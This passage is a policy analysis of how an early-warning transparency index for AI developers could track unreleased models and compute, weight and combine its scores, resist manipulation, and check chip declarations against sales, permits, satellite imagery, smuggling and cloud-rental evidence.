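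A developer might have ten unreleased models because it is hiding something, because nine of them were disappointing, or because it is taking its time over safety tests, so a high count isn't necessarily a bad sign. The change from one quarter to the next would probably be more informative than the count itself, especially if the developer's stock of chips had also grown.

An index should reward early disclosure by measuring **the time from the end of training to disclosure**. Measuring the time to release instead would push developers to release models before testing them. Anthropic could have earned a good score for Mythos by disclosing it early, without selling it to anybody.

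This indicator covers only models that the developer has eventually disclosed, so it misses any that are still secret. Suppose a developer reveals three models after 30, 40 and 50 days, and keeps a fourth secret for 400. Its average is 40 days until the fourth model is disclosed, then rises to 130. The developer therefore gets its better score while the model is still hidden, which is when the danger is greatest. A partial remedy is to ask developers every quarter for the age of the oldest model they have not disclosed by name. A developer that didn't answer would then leave a visible blank, as with hidden training runs.

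**Internal uses** would show whether a model is only stored or already in use. A developer could state whether each model is available only to the team developing it, to a few other teams or to most of the company, and whether it helps to build the next model. Broader use isn't always more dangerous, since five people using a model to find security holes may matter more than 5,000 using it to draft emails. Declaring what kinds of work each model does would help, though developers will object that this reveals their plans.

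A simpler item that may work better than any of these is a quarterly statement from each developer on whether its best internal model beats its best public model on a named test, and roughly by how much. Nobody would need to agree on what counts as one model, and network defenders would learn the size of this gap, which is what they most need to know. The developer might choose a flattering version of the model or skip the test, so the index would have to set the conditions. A general test could also miss a model that is unusually good at one dangerous task.

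### Who could confirm a declaration

Checking that a listed model exists is fairly easy. The developer can publish a hash, a short code calculated from the model file, and a tester with access to the file can later confirm that it gives the same code. Changing a single parameter changes the code completely. But a hash can't show that the list is complete. To check that, someone would have to go through the developer's records of large training runs and find out what became of each one. Every run should lead to a model on the list, a record of deletion or a good explanation.

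Outside testers don't currently have that kind of access. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access it gave a tester before releasing GPT-5.5 was between two and three weeks. It supplied early versions of the model, including some without safety training. Google supplied Gemini 3.1 Pro with the relevant filters switched off. Both companies chose which model the testers could query, so the testers could learn a lot about that model but not how many others the company had. OpenAI's testers also need its approval to publish pre-release results.

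Evaluators who work inside a company should be able to produce a better count. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded outside evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. How much the evaluators can help with a count depends on whether they can look for models without requesting each one by name. They would need to see lists of large training runs and of the models staff can use, with the dates access began. They would also need the right to publish one sentence on whether the company's declaration is complete. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has a pilot arrangement with OpenAI for regular assessments instead of one before each release, which could in principle cover models that are never released.

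In the White House accord of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. An auditor of internal controls normally checks whether a company has sound procedures and follows them, so it would check a list of models only if keeping one were among those procedures. Because the accord is voluntary, an auditor could complain or resign if a company refused to show it a record, but could not force the company to hand it over.

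Illinois's SB 315 provides for outside audits from 2028, which should carry more weight because they are backed by law. The audits will help most if auditors can see the unredacted assessments of internal use and the underlying training records. If auditors only compare a developer's conduct with its own published framework, they could miss a model the developer never assessed. A yearly audit would also come too late to warn of a particular model. It could still deter false quarterly declarations, because a developer would know an auditor might check them within the year.

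When Anthropic heavily redacts a risk report on its most capable models, its policy requires at least one outsider to review a version with only the redactions required by law. The company also shares unredacted reports with many of its employees.

Employees may be the best witnesses, since many teams would know about a model in broad internal use. Whether they would report a false declaration depends partly on the protection they have. Anthropic and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that their whistleblowing policies explicitly cover misleading statements to outsiders about AI capabilities. OpenAI selected the other four kinds of concern on the institute's list, including breaches of the law and of its safety framework, but not that one. A false statement to a voluntary index might breach neither, so an OpenAI employee who reported one would have less certain protection.

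## Scoring, weighting and combining the items

A developer that publishes its stock of chips but hides its training runs could score well or badly, depending on how much each item counts and how the scorers combine them. Changing either of these can alter a ranking even if no developer changes what it discloses.

### Points and grades

The Foundation Model Transparency Index awards one point per indicator. Its two scorers agreed on 89.4% of their decisions in 2025, up from 85.2% in 2023, according to Wan and colleagues. Some of this agreement is due to chance, since companies earned about 41% of the points and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about 52% of the time. The scorers disagreed 138 times, or about 11 times per company, and settled each case by discussion. Google finished only two points ahead of Amazon, so a few of those discussions could have reversed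 their order.

The AI Safety Index relies instead on the judgement of seven experts, who grade each domain using whatever weights they choose. The Future of Life Institute converts the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them. OpenAI dropped from a C+ in the previous edition to a C because its average of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If the overall score is a plain average across domains, OpenAI would have kept its C+ if about three experts had each raised its grade in one domain by a third of a grade.

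An expert can see that a long answer contains very little, whereas a yes-or-no rule may give it credit. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell which weights produced a result or how far the experts disagreed. Someone using an index for early warning has to trace a fall in the score to the item that caused it, which is much easier when each item earns points. A more basic problem with using the AI Safety Index for this purpose is that none of its 37 indicators is about a company's compute.

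### Equal points are still weights

*An Explainable and Interpretable Composite Indicator Based on Decision Rules* (2025) points out that leaving weights out amounts to making them all equal. When every indicator is worth one point, a topic's weight depends on how many indicators the designers included for it. The Stanford index has 20 indicators on training data and nine on compute, so training data counts for more than twice as much. Four indicators, including one for publishing terms of use, have no effect on the ranking because every company earned the point.

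Ranking the companies by the nine compute indicators alone gives a very different order:

| Company | Total, of 100 | Overall rank | Compute points, of 9 | Compute rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 1 | 9 (100%) | 1= |
| Writer | 72 | 2 | 9 (100%) | 1= |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 3 | 2 (22%) | 4= |
| Anthropic | 46 | 4 | 0 | 10= |
| Google | 41 | 5 | 1 (11%) | 6= |
| Amazon | 39 | 6 | 1 (11%) | 6= |
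| OpenAI | 35 | 7 | 0 | 10= |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 8 | 4 (44%) | 3 |
| Meta | 31 | 9 | 2 (22%) | 4= |
| Alibaba | 26 | 10 | 1 (11%) | 6= |
| Mistral | 18 | 11 | 0 | 10= |
| Midjourney | 14 | 12= | 0 | 10= |
| xAI | 14 | 12= | 1 (11%) | 6= |

Wan and colleagues give two different totals for Anthropic (43 and 46) and for Meta (28 and 31). Only the higher totals fit their average of 40.69. A total of 31 also fits the 29-point fall that Stanford CRFM reports for Meta on the index's page.

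Anthropic drops from fourth to joint last, and DeepSeek rises from eighth to third. Anthropic earned most of its points for what it says about risks, safeguards and rules for users, which is useful to customers but not to someone watching for a build-up of compute.

Even the compute ranking separates the companies less than it seems to. Without the point for naming a compute provider, Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI would join the four companies already at zero, leaving eight of the 13 tied. Those eight would include most of the developers with the largest models, which fits Wan and colleagues' finding that disclosure is worst for the models thought to use the most compute.

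### What adding hides and multiplying reveals

The standard reference on composite indicators, which combine several scores into one, is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The handbook warns that when scorers add items up, a strength in one area compensates for a gap in another. The weights determine how much of one is needed to offset the other. In the Stanford index, a company can make up for withholding the compute used in its final training run by publishing a log of changes to its model, because each is worth one point.

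Multiplying the scores makes compensation harder. For three topics with equal weights, the scorer multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, which gives their geometric mean. Suppose two developers receive scores out of 100 for how fully they declare their chips, their large training runs and their unreleased models:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 90 | 60 |
| Large training runs | 90 | 60 |
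| Unreleased models | 10 | 60 |
| Ordinary average | 63 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 43 | 60 |

A has the higher ordinary average, although it has disclosed almost nothing about its unreleased models. B has a much higher geometric mean. B should rank higher in an early-warning index, because a developer with something to hide can be open about everything else.

A serious drawback of multiplication is that a single zero makes the whole score zero. Wan and colleagues report results for 15 major topics, and only IBM and Writer scored above zero on all of them. Multiplying across those topics would give the other 11 companies a total of zero, so AI21 Labs, with 66 points, would tie with xAI, which has 14.

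Scorers can avoid this by replacing each zero with a small number, but the result then depends heavily on the number they choose. If A disclosed nothing about its unreleased models, replacing that zero with 1 would give a geometric mean of 20, while replacing it with 10 would give 43 again.

The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which scores countries, keeps the ordinary average partly for this reason. According to its statistical review, letting high scores offset low ones remains vital while countries are at an early stage, when few have a balanced record. That argument is good for an index meant to encourage progress but weaker for early warning, where users are looking for gaps.

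A simple rule may work better than either kind of average. *An Explainable and Interpretable Composite Indicator Based on Decision Rules* describes scores built from "if..., then..." rules. An early-warning index could add up the points as usual but cap the score at 40 if a developer doesn't declare its total stock of chips. Readers would understand at once why a developer had scored exactly 40, and a missing minor item would not cancel the points earned on other items.

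### Testing a ranking by changing the weights

Nobody can prove that compute should count for 9% of a score rather than 20%, but scorers can try many different weights and report which results hold. In the example above, A stays ahead of B on the ordinary average only while unreleased models count for less than 37.5% of the score. Their weight starts at 33.3%, so raising it by five percentage points would put B ahead. If someone drew the weight at random from within five points of 33.3%, A would win about 92% of the time. Readers should therefore treat A's lead as fragile.

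*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), which ranks industries, contains a fuller version of this test. Its author drew 10,000 random sets of weights, each within five points of the original, and five reference industries moved by an average of only 0.19 places. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which scores how well governments are prepared for the possibility of sentient AI, also passed a test with changes of five points, in which its top two and bottom two places stayed the same. Such tests address the statistician Andrea Saltelli's warning that people can build an untested composite indicator to support any conclusion they like.

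However, five points is a small change, and a ranking can pass such a test without being much use for a particular purpose. Raising the weight of compute in the Stanford index from 9% to 14%, and reducing the other weights in proportion, only breaks the tie between xAI and Midjourney at the bottom. DeepSeek overtakes Anthropic once compute reaches about 31%, and at 50% Anthropic is eighth. Someone worried about a build-up of compute could easily want a weight of 50%. The test should cover the full range of weights that the index's users might want.

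Grouping the indicators differently also changes the ranking. If each of the 15 major topics counted equally, compute would make up just under 7% of the score, Amazon would overtake Google and Meta would overtake DeepSeek. When the reviewers of the responsible AI index replaced its weights of 60%, 10% and 30% with equal ones, a few countries moved noticeably, mainly in the middle of the table.

Publishing a range of ranks for each developer would therefore be more honest. Under the weights tried here, IBM is always first or joint first, while Anthropic ranges from fourth to joint last.

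### Making a large stock count for more

The scoring so far gives secrecy about 1,000 chips the same weight as secrecy about 5 million. A well-known index of financial secrecy corrects for a similar problem, in which a small island and a large financial centre may have equally secretive laws but hide very different amounts of money.

Tax Justice Network's *Financial Secrecy Index Methodology* (2025) describes how this campaign group scores 141 countries and territories. Each receives a secrecy score from 0 to 100, the average of 20 indicators, with 100 the most secretive. The group then estimates each one's share of the financial services that countries provide to foreigners. U4's *What the Financial Secrecy Index tells us about corruption today*, from an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, gives the current formula in words, which amounts to:

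index value = (secrecy score)³ × ∛(share of the world's cross-border financial services)

BVI News' *BVI ranked in top 20 countries enabling financial secrecy* (2025) shows the effect. The British Virgin Islands scored 72 for secrecy and ranked 16th. The United Kingdom scored 45 but ranked 20th, because it provides many more financial services. The cube of 72 is about four times the cube of 45, so the United Kingdom would need roughly 70 times the islands' share of the market to get the same overall score. The United States ranked first, according to Corruption Watch's *Tax Justice Network financial secrecy a growing driver of autocracy* (2025).

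The cube and cube root keep size from dominating the ranking. Tax Justice Network's *Why do we include a scale weight in our index?* explains that secrecy scores ranged from 38 to 80 at the time, while size varied enormously between St Lucia and the United States. Under simple multiplication, a country could thoroughly reform its laws and hardly move in the ranking.

For compute, the same formula could produce an odd result:

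| | Developer C | Developer D |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 5 million | 50,000 |
| Secrecy score | 50 | 90 |
| Secrecy × chips | 250 million | 4.5 million |
| Secrecy³ × ∛chips | 21 million | 27 million |

The formula ranks D as the greater concern, although C has 100 times as many chips and is open about only half of what scorers ask. If the secrecy score roughly tracks the share of chips that a developer hides, C is hiding about 2.5 million chips and D about 45,000. Multiplying the secrecy score by the number of chips suits early warning better because it gives the most weight to large hidden stocks, whereas the Tax Justice Network also wants to give small jurisdictions a reason to reform.

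Both formulas need a figure for size that doesn't come from the party being scored. The Tax Justice Network relies mainly on International Monetary Fund statistics and fills gaps by extrapolating from data on financial assets. For AI chips, outside estimates rest partly on what owners disclose, which makes the weighting circular. Hiding chips worsens a developer's secrecy score but also lowers its estimated size, and the second effect could be larger.

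Suppose a developer has 1 million chips and outsiders know of only 125,000. With simple multiplication, its index value is an eighth of what it should be. With the cube root in the Tax Justice Network's formula, it is half. The cube root also reduces the effect of uncertain estimates. The top of Epoch AI's range for chips smuggled into China is more than five times the bottom, but the cube roots of the two figures differ by a factor of less than two.

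One way to reduce the circularity is to use the top of the estimated range for any developer that declares nothing. If outsiders estimate that a developer has between 200,000 and 900,000 chips, the index would use 900,000 until the developer declared a figure and gave some evidence for it. Developers with fewer chips than the top estimate would then have a reason to declare. This would not help with a cluster so well hidden that no outside estimate accounts for it.

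### Groups and missing answers

Many developers belong to corporate groups, so scorers have to decide how to combine the members' scores. The Tax Justice Network faces the same choice with the United Kingdom and its overseas territories. It considers four options: the group's worst score on each indicator, the worst total of any member, a simple average, and an average weighted by size.

The choice matters when different members hide different things. Suppose one subsidiary declares its chips but not its training runs, and another does the reverse. Each has a secrecy score of 50, and so does the group under the last three options. Taking the worst score on each indicator gives 100, since neither the group's chips nor its training runs are fully public. That is the safest option for early warning, because a group could otherwise move secret projects between subsidiaries and keep a moderate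 score.

The Tax Justice Network is also strict about questions that don't apply to a country. A country that has not signed the agreement for exchanging information on bank accounts can't publish statistics about those exchanges, and it receives the maximum secrecy score for them. An early-warning index for chips and training runs should do the same, rather than make the Stanford team's concession to companies whose suppliers hold the figures, because the public lacks the information whatever the reason. It could still record the reason next to the score.

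### Comparing one year with another

The average score in the Stanford index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. It would be natural to conclude that companies opened up and then closed again. But the team scored a different set of companies each year, and following the same companies gives a much calmer picture:

| Average score | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
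| All companies scored that year (10, 14 and 13) | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| The six scored in all three years | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| The nine scored in both 2024 and 2025 | – | 55 | 49 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports in both 2024 and 2025 | – | 56 | 54 |

Most of the 17-point fall in 2025 comes from changes in which developers were in the index and who wrote their reports. Some high scorers from 2024 were missing, including the BigCode project, and the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged less than 22 points. Among companies that wrote reports in both years, the average hardly changed.

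That steady average offers little reassurance for early warning, though. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while the other five companies fell from an average of 54 to 42, with Meta losing 29 points. The developers most able to carry out a very large training run were mostly becoming less open, but gains by two companies that could not carry out such a run kept the average steady.

The earlier rise is also hard to interpret because companies began writing their own reports in 2024, though the indicators stayed the same. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that each company published new information on 16.6 indicators, on average. Part of the rise was therefore a real gain in public information. The rest may reflect answers that were already public but that the first search had missed or judged too vague.

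The indicators also changed in 2025. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, and 55 were new. The team adapted the other 36 from old ones and made several stricter. A company used to earn a point for any clear description of what its model could do, but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained for. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore have lost points.

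The compute items changed less than most, so their trend is a little easier to interpret. The share of compute points that companies earned rose from 17% to 51% in 2024, then fell to 26% in 2025. The same changes in companies and reporting affect these figures, so the fall probably overstates how much companies reduced their disclosure.

Scores can also change because a company has chosen a new flagship model. Mistral's 2024 flagship was open for anyone to download, but its 2025 flagship was closed, so the company lost the point for open weights. This is a real change in what the public can see, but it may reflect only the release of a new product. Items about a developer's total stock of chips would not have this problem.

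Designers have good reasons to revise an index. Bommasani and colleagues note that the Human Development Index, the UN's measure of living standards, changed several times in the 1990s and 2000s, largely in response to academic criticism, and is still widely trusted. The Future of Life Institute has revised its index more cautiously than the Stanford team, keeping 35 of its indicators in the latest edition and adding two. Designers of an early-warning index could keep its main items fixed for several years. When they had to change one, they could score every developer under both the old and new versions for a year, so that users could see how much of a fall in score came from the change.

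Since 2025 the Tax Justice Network has revised its indicators in batches every few months, instead of all together about every two years, and it updates the size figures once a year. Readers learn of a new law much sooner, but the total on any given day combines information of different ages, and a country's rank can change because another country's figures changed. A compute index updated this way would need a date beside every item.

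### Manipulation and the urge to climb

The World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking is the best-known case of a publisher altering its own results. The bank ranked up to 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company. In 2021 it ended the series after the law firm WilmerHale found irregularities in the figures for four countries. China would have fallen to 85th in the 2018 edition, but staff changed some of its data and it came 78th. The firm blamed pressure from the bank's leaders, who were then seeking members' support for more capital. Kristalina Georgieva, the bank's chief executive at the time, disputed the findings about her.

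The changes raised China's score by only about one point out of 100. Where countries have similar scores, a small adjustment to a few items can move one of them up several places, and outsiders would probably not notice. The investigators also found that staff had considered including data from Hong Kong, which would have raised China's score without falsifying any figures. People compiling a compute index would face similar temptations when deciding whose holdings should include each data centre.

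A publisher can also change a country's rank by changing the method, even if the country's data stay the same. Chile fell from 34th to 57th in *Doing Business* between the 2014 and 2017 editions. Paul Romer, then the World Bank's chief economist, said in 2018 that the decline came mainly from changes in method and that business conditions had not worsened on the earlier measures. Publishing results under both methods, as suggested above, would have made this obvious at the time.

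People who score AI companies have their own conflicts of interest, since the field is small and people change jobs within it. One of the lead researchers on the 2025 Stanford index took a job at Google that October. Wan and colleagues disclose this, and state that the scores were final by then and that a colleague independently reviewed his work. Disclosure helps, but letting readers check the scores themselves protects them better. The Tax Justice Network publishes the data behind each indicator for anyone to download, and an early-warning index should do the same with every declaration and decision.

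The parties being ranked also change their behaviour. In *Politics by Number* (2015), Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons studied the yearly report in which the US government grades other countries on human trafficking. Countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once they appeared in the report, and also when the United States put them on a watch list. In *The Power of Ranking* (2019), Kelley, Simmons and Rush Doshi found that governments chose reforms strategically to improve their position in *Doing Business*. India, for example, had several government agencies working together on its rank.

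Companies seem to respond in much the same way. Bommasani and colleagues describe two audits of face recognition software, in 2017 and 2018. The three companies named in the first audit had greatly reduced the gaps in accuracy between demographic groups by the second. Two companies added in the second audit had gaps about as large as the first three had started with. This suggests that public naming prompted the improvement, though three companies are a small sample. Responses can also vary widely. AI21 Labs gained 50 points between its first and second appearances in the Stanford index, while OpenAI gained one.

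These reactions are useful if the aim is to make developers more open, but less clearly useful for early warning, because developers learn what earns points. In 2025 almost every IBM disclosure copied the format of the Stanford team's sample answers. This isn't dishonest, and it makes the reports easier to compare, but part of a high score may then reflect practice at filling in the form.

The risk of gaming also depends on what the index rewards. The trafficking report led governments to pass laws, which anyone can look up. A government or developer can climb a compute index by publishing a chip count, and it earns the same points even if the count leaves out half its chips.

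## Checking compute declarations against outside evidence

OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Chip makers publish how much power their chips draw, so an outsider can turn these figures into rough chip counts. The 2025 figure comes to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI also divided the $16 billion that OpenAI spent on cloud compute that year, according to press reports, by plausible hourly prices and got a broadly similar number.

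This agreement is good evidence that OpenAI's figure is correct, but much weaker evidence that it is complete. Both methods probably leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, and including them might add about 25% to the figure.

Anthropic's compute is harder to estimate. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at around 70% of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was just over 40% of OpenAI's. Applied to the 1.7 million figure for OpenAI, those shares give 1.2 million and 0.7 million H100-equivalents. The memo and the bill could both be right if Anthropic added much of its compute late in the year. Epoch AI estimated 1 million or more, partly because a single Amazon campus in Indiana held about 500,000 for Anthropic.

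### Evidence that needs no consent

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to check whether countries are complying with an international AI agreement. Five need little or no cooperation from the suspected country: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Governments can do more with these than the public can, because they can spy on power grids and read banks' reports of suspicious payments. The table lists evidence that an index could use without such powers.

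| Evidence | What it shows | When it arrives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Roughly how many chips exist | After each quarter's accounts | Who has the chips now |
| Company accounts and reported deals | Spending on data centres and rented compute | Usually after the quarter, though some deals become public earlier | Private companies, and which chips the money bought |
| Building and power permits | Planned size, backup power and often the owner | Often before construction | Changes of plan, and places that don't publish permits |
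| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling equipment and progress of construction | During construction | Types of chip, users, and small or disguised sites |
| Trade records | Shipments that one country reports and another doesn't | Often a year or more later | Chips made at home, and goods under a false label |
| Published papers and model pages | Type of chip used to train a model | On or after release | Unreleased models, and usually the number of chips |

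Chip sales give the best estimate of the world's total AI compute. Most chipmakers don't disclose exact sales, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates Nvidia's and AMD's by dividing their revenue among the types of chip, with 90% confidence intervals where possible. The first buyer may be a server maker or a cloud company, so sales figures are a poor guide to which developer will use the chips.

Reported deals provide some outside evidence. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A deal that large is hard to keep secret, but smaller ones between developers and cloud companies often stay secret.

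Permits and satellite images are the most useful evidence for early warning because they can be available before the chips are installed. American data centres normally need an air quality permit for their backup diesel generators. The permit gives the number and size of the generators, and the application may include blueprints and the owner's name. But companies change their plans. Microsoft paused construction of the second phase of its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin in January 2025, so anyone relying on the original schedule would have expected the chips too soon. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore recommends combining permits and company statements with images.

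### From a photograph to a chip count

To recognise an AI data centre from above, Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling units, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. Free, low-resolution images are enough to show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit takes images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres. The fans indicate how much heat the equipment can remove, which is close to how much power the computers draw. Epoch AI then estimates the number of chips:

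number of chips = power of the computing equipment ÷ (power per chip × allowance for other equipment)

Suppose the cooling points to 100 megawatts of computing equipment, and each chip draws 1,000 watts and is twice as fast as an H100. For servers other than Nvidia's, Epoch AI usually multiplies chip power by 1.74, which gives about 57,000 chips, or 115,000 H100-equivalents. If the owner had installed an older chip with the same power draw and half the speed, the building would look the same but hold only 57,000 H100-equivalents.

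Epoch AI often has to infer the type of chip in a data center from the owner and the opening date. To do this, it uses its own estimates of who owns which chips, which are based partly on company disclosures. Checking declarations against photographs is therefore less independent of the companies than it seems.

The power estimates are surprisingly accurate. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its cooling model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. These results slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted it using the same data. Its further analysis suggests that an estimate of computing power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. In the example, that is a range of 82,000 to 161,000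 H100-equivalents, assuming the chip has been identified correctly.

Larger errors happen when analysts misread the equipment. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Fairwater for evaporative towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Using several sources of evidence helps catch such errors. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates of each building's power capacity ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

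### How much of the world the databases cover

One of Epoch AI's two databases of sites lists more than 500 clusters and supercomputers and was last updated in March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The database covers only 10% to 20% of global performance, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' news brief *Epoch AI*, which cites Epoch AI's documentation.

The other covers AI data centres. It started with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the H100-equivalents delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites holding an estimated 44%. Epoch AI has since raised the estimate to 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

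More than half of the world's AI compute is thus probably missing from the larger database, with an interval from about a fifth to 70%. Much of the missing compute may not be secret. Epoch AI leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024 and warns that many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. Coverage is also thinner outside the United States, although Epoch AI has estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre. A site's absence from the database is therefore very weak evidence that its owner is hiding it.

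### Looking for 100,000 missing chips

If every owner in the world declared its stock, outsiders could also look for hidden chips by subtracting the declared total from the number of chips sold and asking about any shortfall. This works only if the shortfall is larger than the errors in the estimates.

| Quantity at the end of 2025, unless stated | H100-equivalents | Share of chips sold |
|---|---|---|
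| Chips sold | 20 million | 100% |
| Chips operating, if installation takes one quarter | 16 million | 80% |
| Chips operating, if installation takes two quarters | 12 million | 60% |
| Compute used by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | Under 4 million | Under 20% |
| Epoch AI's correction to its tally of chips by owner in April 2026 | 1 million | 5% |
| A hidden cluster | 100,000 | 0.5% |

Even with the shorter delay, 4 million of the chips sold were not yet operating. That is more than Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined, and 40 times the size of the hidden cluster. Nobody outside the industry knows the average delay well enough to narrow this estimate. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but by late that year it took only weeks. Chip makers may also record a sale before the cloud company takes delivery, for instance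 when a server maker buys the chips first.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s is small in this table, but running at 20% to 60% of peak speed for 100 days, it could complete a training run of 1.7 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is well above California's threshold.

An index could remove most of the uncertainty about installation by asking owners to declare every chip they have received, including those still in boxes. Outsiders could then compare the declarations with the 20 million chips sold. But the sales figure is an estimate, and adding up many owners' stocks can introduce errors. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected its own tally of chips by owner, which had mistakenly counted some of Oracle's chips twice and was about 1 million too high, as many chips as ten hidden clusters of 100,000 would contain.

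Subtracting declared holdings from declared shipments could work much better for a single supplier or country. If Nvidia declared that it had shipped 500,000 chips to a country and owners there declared 400,000, then 100,000 chips, or 20% of the shipments, would be unaccounted for. This method would require Nvidia to disclose shipments by destination, and chips resold abroad would still look hidden.

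### Smuggled chips

The 20 million already includes chips smuggled into China, since somebody bought them legally first, but smuggling changes who should declare them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) traces nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents through indictments and investigative reporting. That is about the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggled compute, which has a median of 660,000 and a high end of 1.6 million. Anything above the low end is an allowance for undocumented smuggling. If the median is right, outsiders have direct evidence of less than half of the smuggled compute.

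The estimates also come late. CNAS (2025) published its estimate of 2024 chip smuggling in June 2025, with a median of about 140,000 chips and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS extrapolated from known cases, as Epoch AI later did for a longer period. A developer could have completed several large training runs on those chips before the estimate appeared.

Trade records are another source of evidence. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At around $30,000 per H100, the difference would buy roughly 100,000 of them, or fewer once the rest of each server is included. The gap is consistent with smuggling, as Epoch AI says, but customs officials in the two countries may also have classified the same goods differently. The UN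 arms register allows the same comparison between importers' and exporters' records.

### Rented chips

Renting is harder to detect because no chip moves. When Anthropic took over Colossus 1, satellite images would have shown the same buildings and cooling equipment as before. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a paper based on the clusters database, found that the United States had about 75% of AI supercomputer performance and China 15%, but it cautions that a machine's location doesn't necessarily show who uses it.

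It is very uncertain how much compute Chinese companies rent from US cloud providers. US-headquartered providers account for about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold, and Chinese companies could be renting anywhere from 670,000 to about 9 million of these, according to the blog post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. The upper figure is a limit on what might be available, and the post's main conclusion is that nobody outside the providers knows the real number. If smuggled chips are about a third of China's compute, the country has roughly 2 million H100-equivalents. Renting could therefore add a third to the compute Chinese developers can use, or multiply it by more than five.

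Cloud companies could supply most of the information about who rents compute, since they know whom they bill. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a rule requiring them to identify their customers. Even with such a rule, a customer could rent through a foreign subsidiary or a shell company. An index cannot impose the rule, but it could award a point to cloud companies that publish how much compute they rent to customers from each country.

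Epoch AI's data on chip owners doesn't track use, and most frontier developers don't own the chips they train on, so Epoch AI estimates their use separately. Ownership can also be a poor guide to use within one company. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, so it is unclear whether its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had more compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, even though Google owned about three times as much as OpenAI rented.

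### What published models reveal

Developers sometimes describe their hardware when they release a model. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, looked for these descriptions on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. They started with the 4,000 most downloaded models in early May 2026 and reported results for 3,876.

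For each model, software searched the description page, any linked research paper and any linked code for signs of a particular maker's chips. A mention of CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, could be enough to identify the maker. When the signs were weaker, a language model decided. The team found signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 models, or 41%, and no public sign of the training hardware for more than 40%.

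The true share without disclosure could well be higher, because code that mentions CUDA may only explain how to run the model on an Nvidia chip, whatever hardware the developer trained it on. But some developers disclose their hardware only in Chinese-language announcements, which the search could have missed. Closed models are no better documented, since Epoch AI's database of notable models lists the training hardware for only 38% of them.

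The audit's main limitation for an early-warning index is that it looked for the type of chip, not how many there were. A page that mentions H100s may refer to eight or 80,000. The most downloaded models are also often small enough for many people to run, so missing information about them is rarely alarming. The audit is more useful for checking what large developers say. For example, according to press reports, DeepSeek has trained on Huawei's Ascend chips, but the team found no mention of this in the company's model pages or technical reports.

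A model's answers can also reveal the hardware it runs on. Computers round off sums, and different chips add numbers in different orders, so the same model can behave slightly differently on each chip. Ríos and colleagues cite research that used these differences to identify the hardware serving a model. An outsider with access to the model could use this method to check a claim about which chips serve customers, but not a claim about how many there are.

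### Why correctness is easier to check than completeness

Suppose a developer declares 500,000 H100-equivalents at a known site. If the declaration is true, an estimate with a typical error of up to a factor of 1.4 will usually fall between about 360,000 and 700,000. Analysts could reasonably question the developer if estimates from the site's cooling and its permits were both around 1 million. An estimate of 450,000 would give them no reason to, because it is within the expected error.

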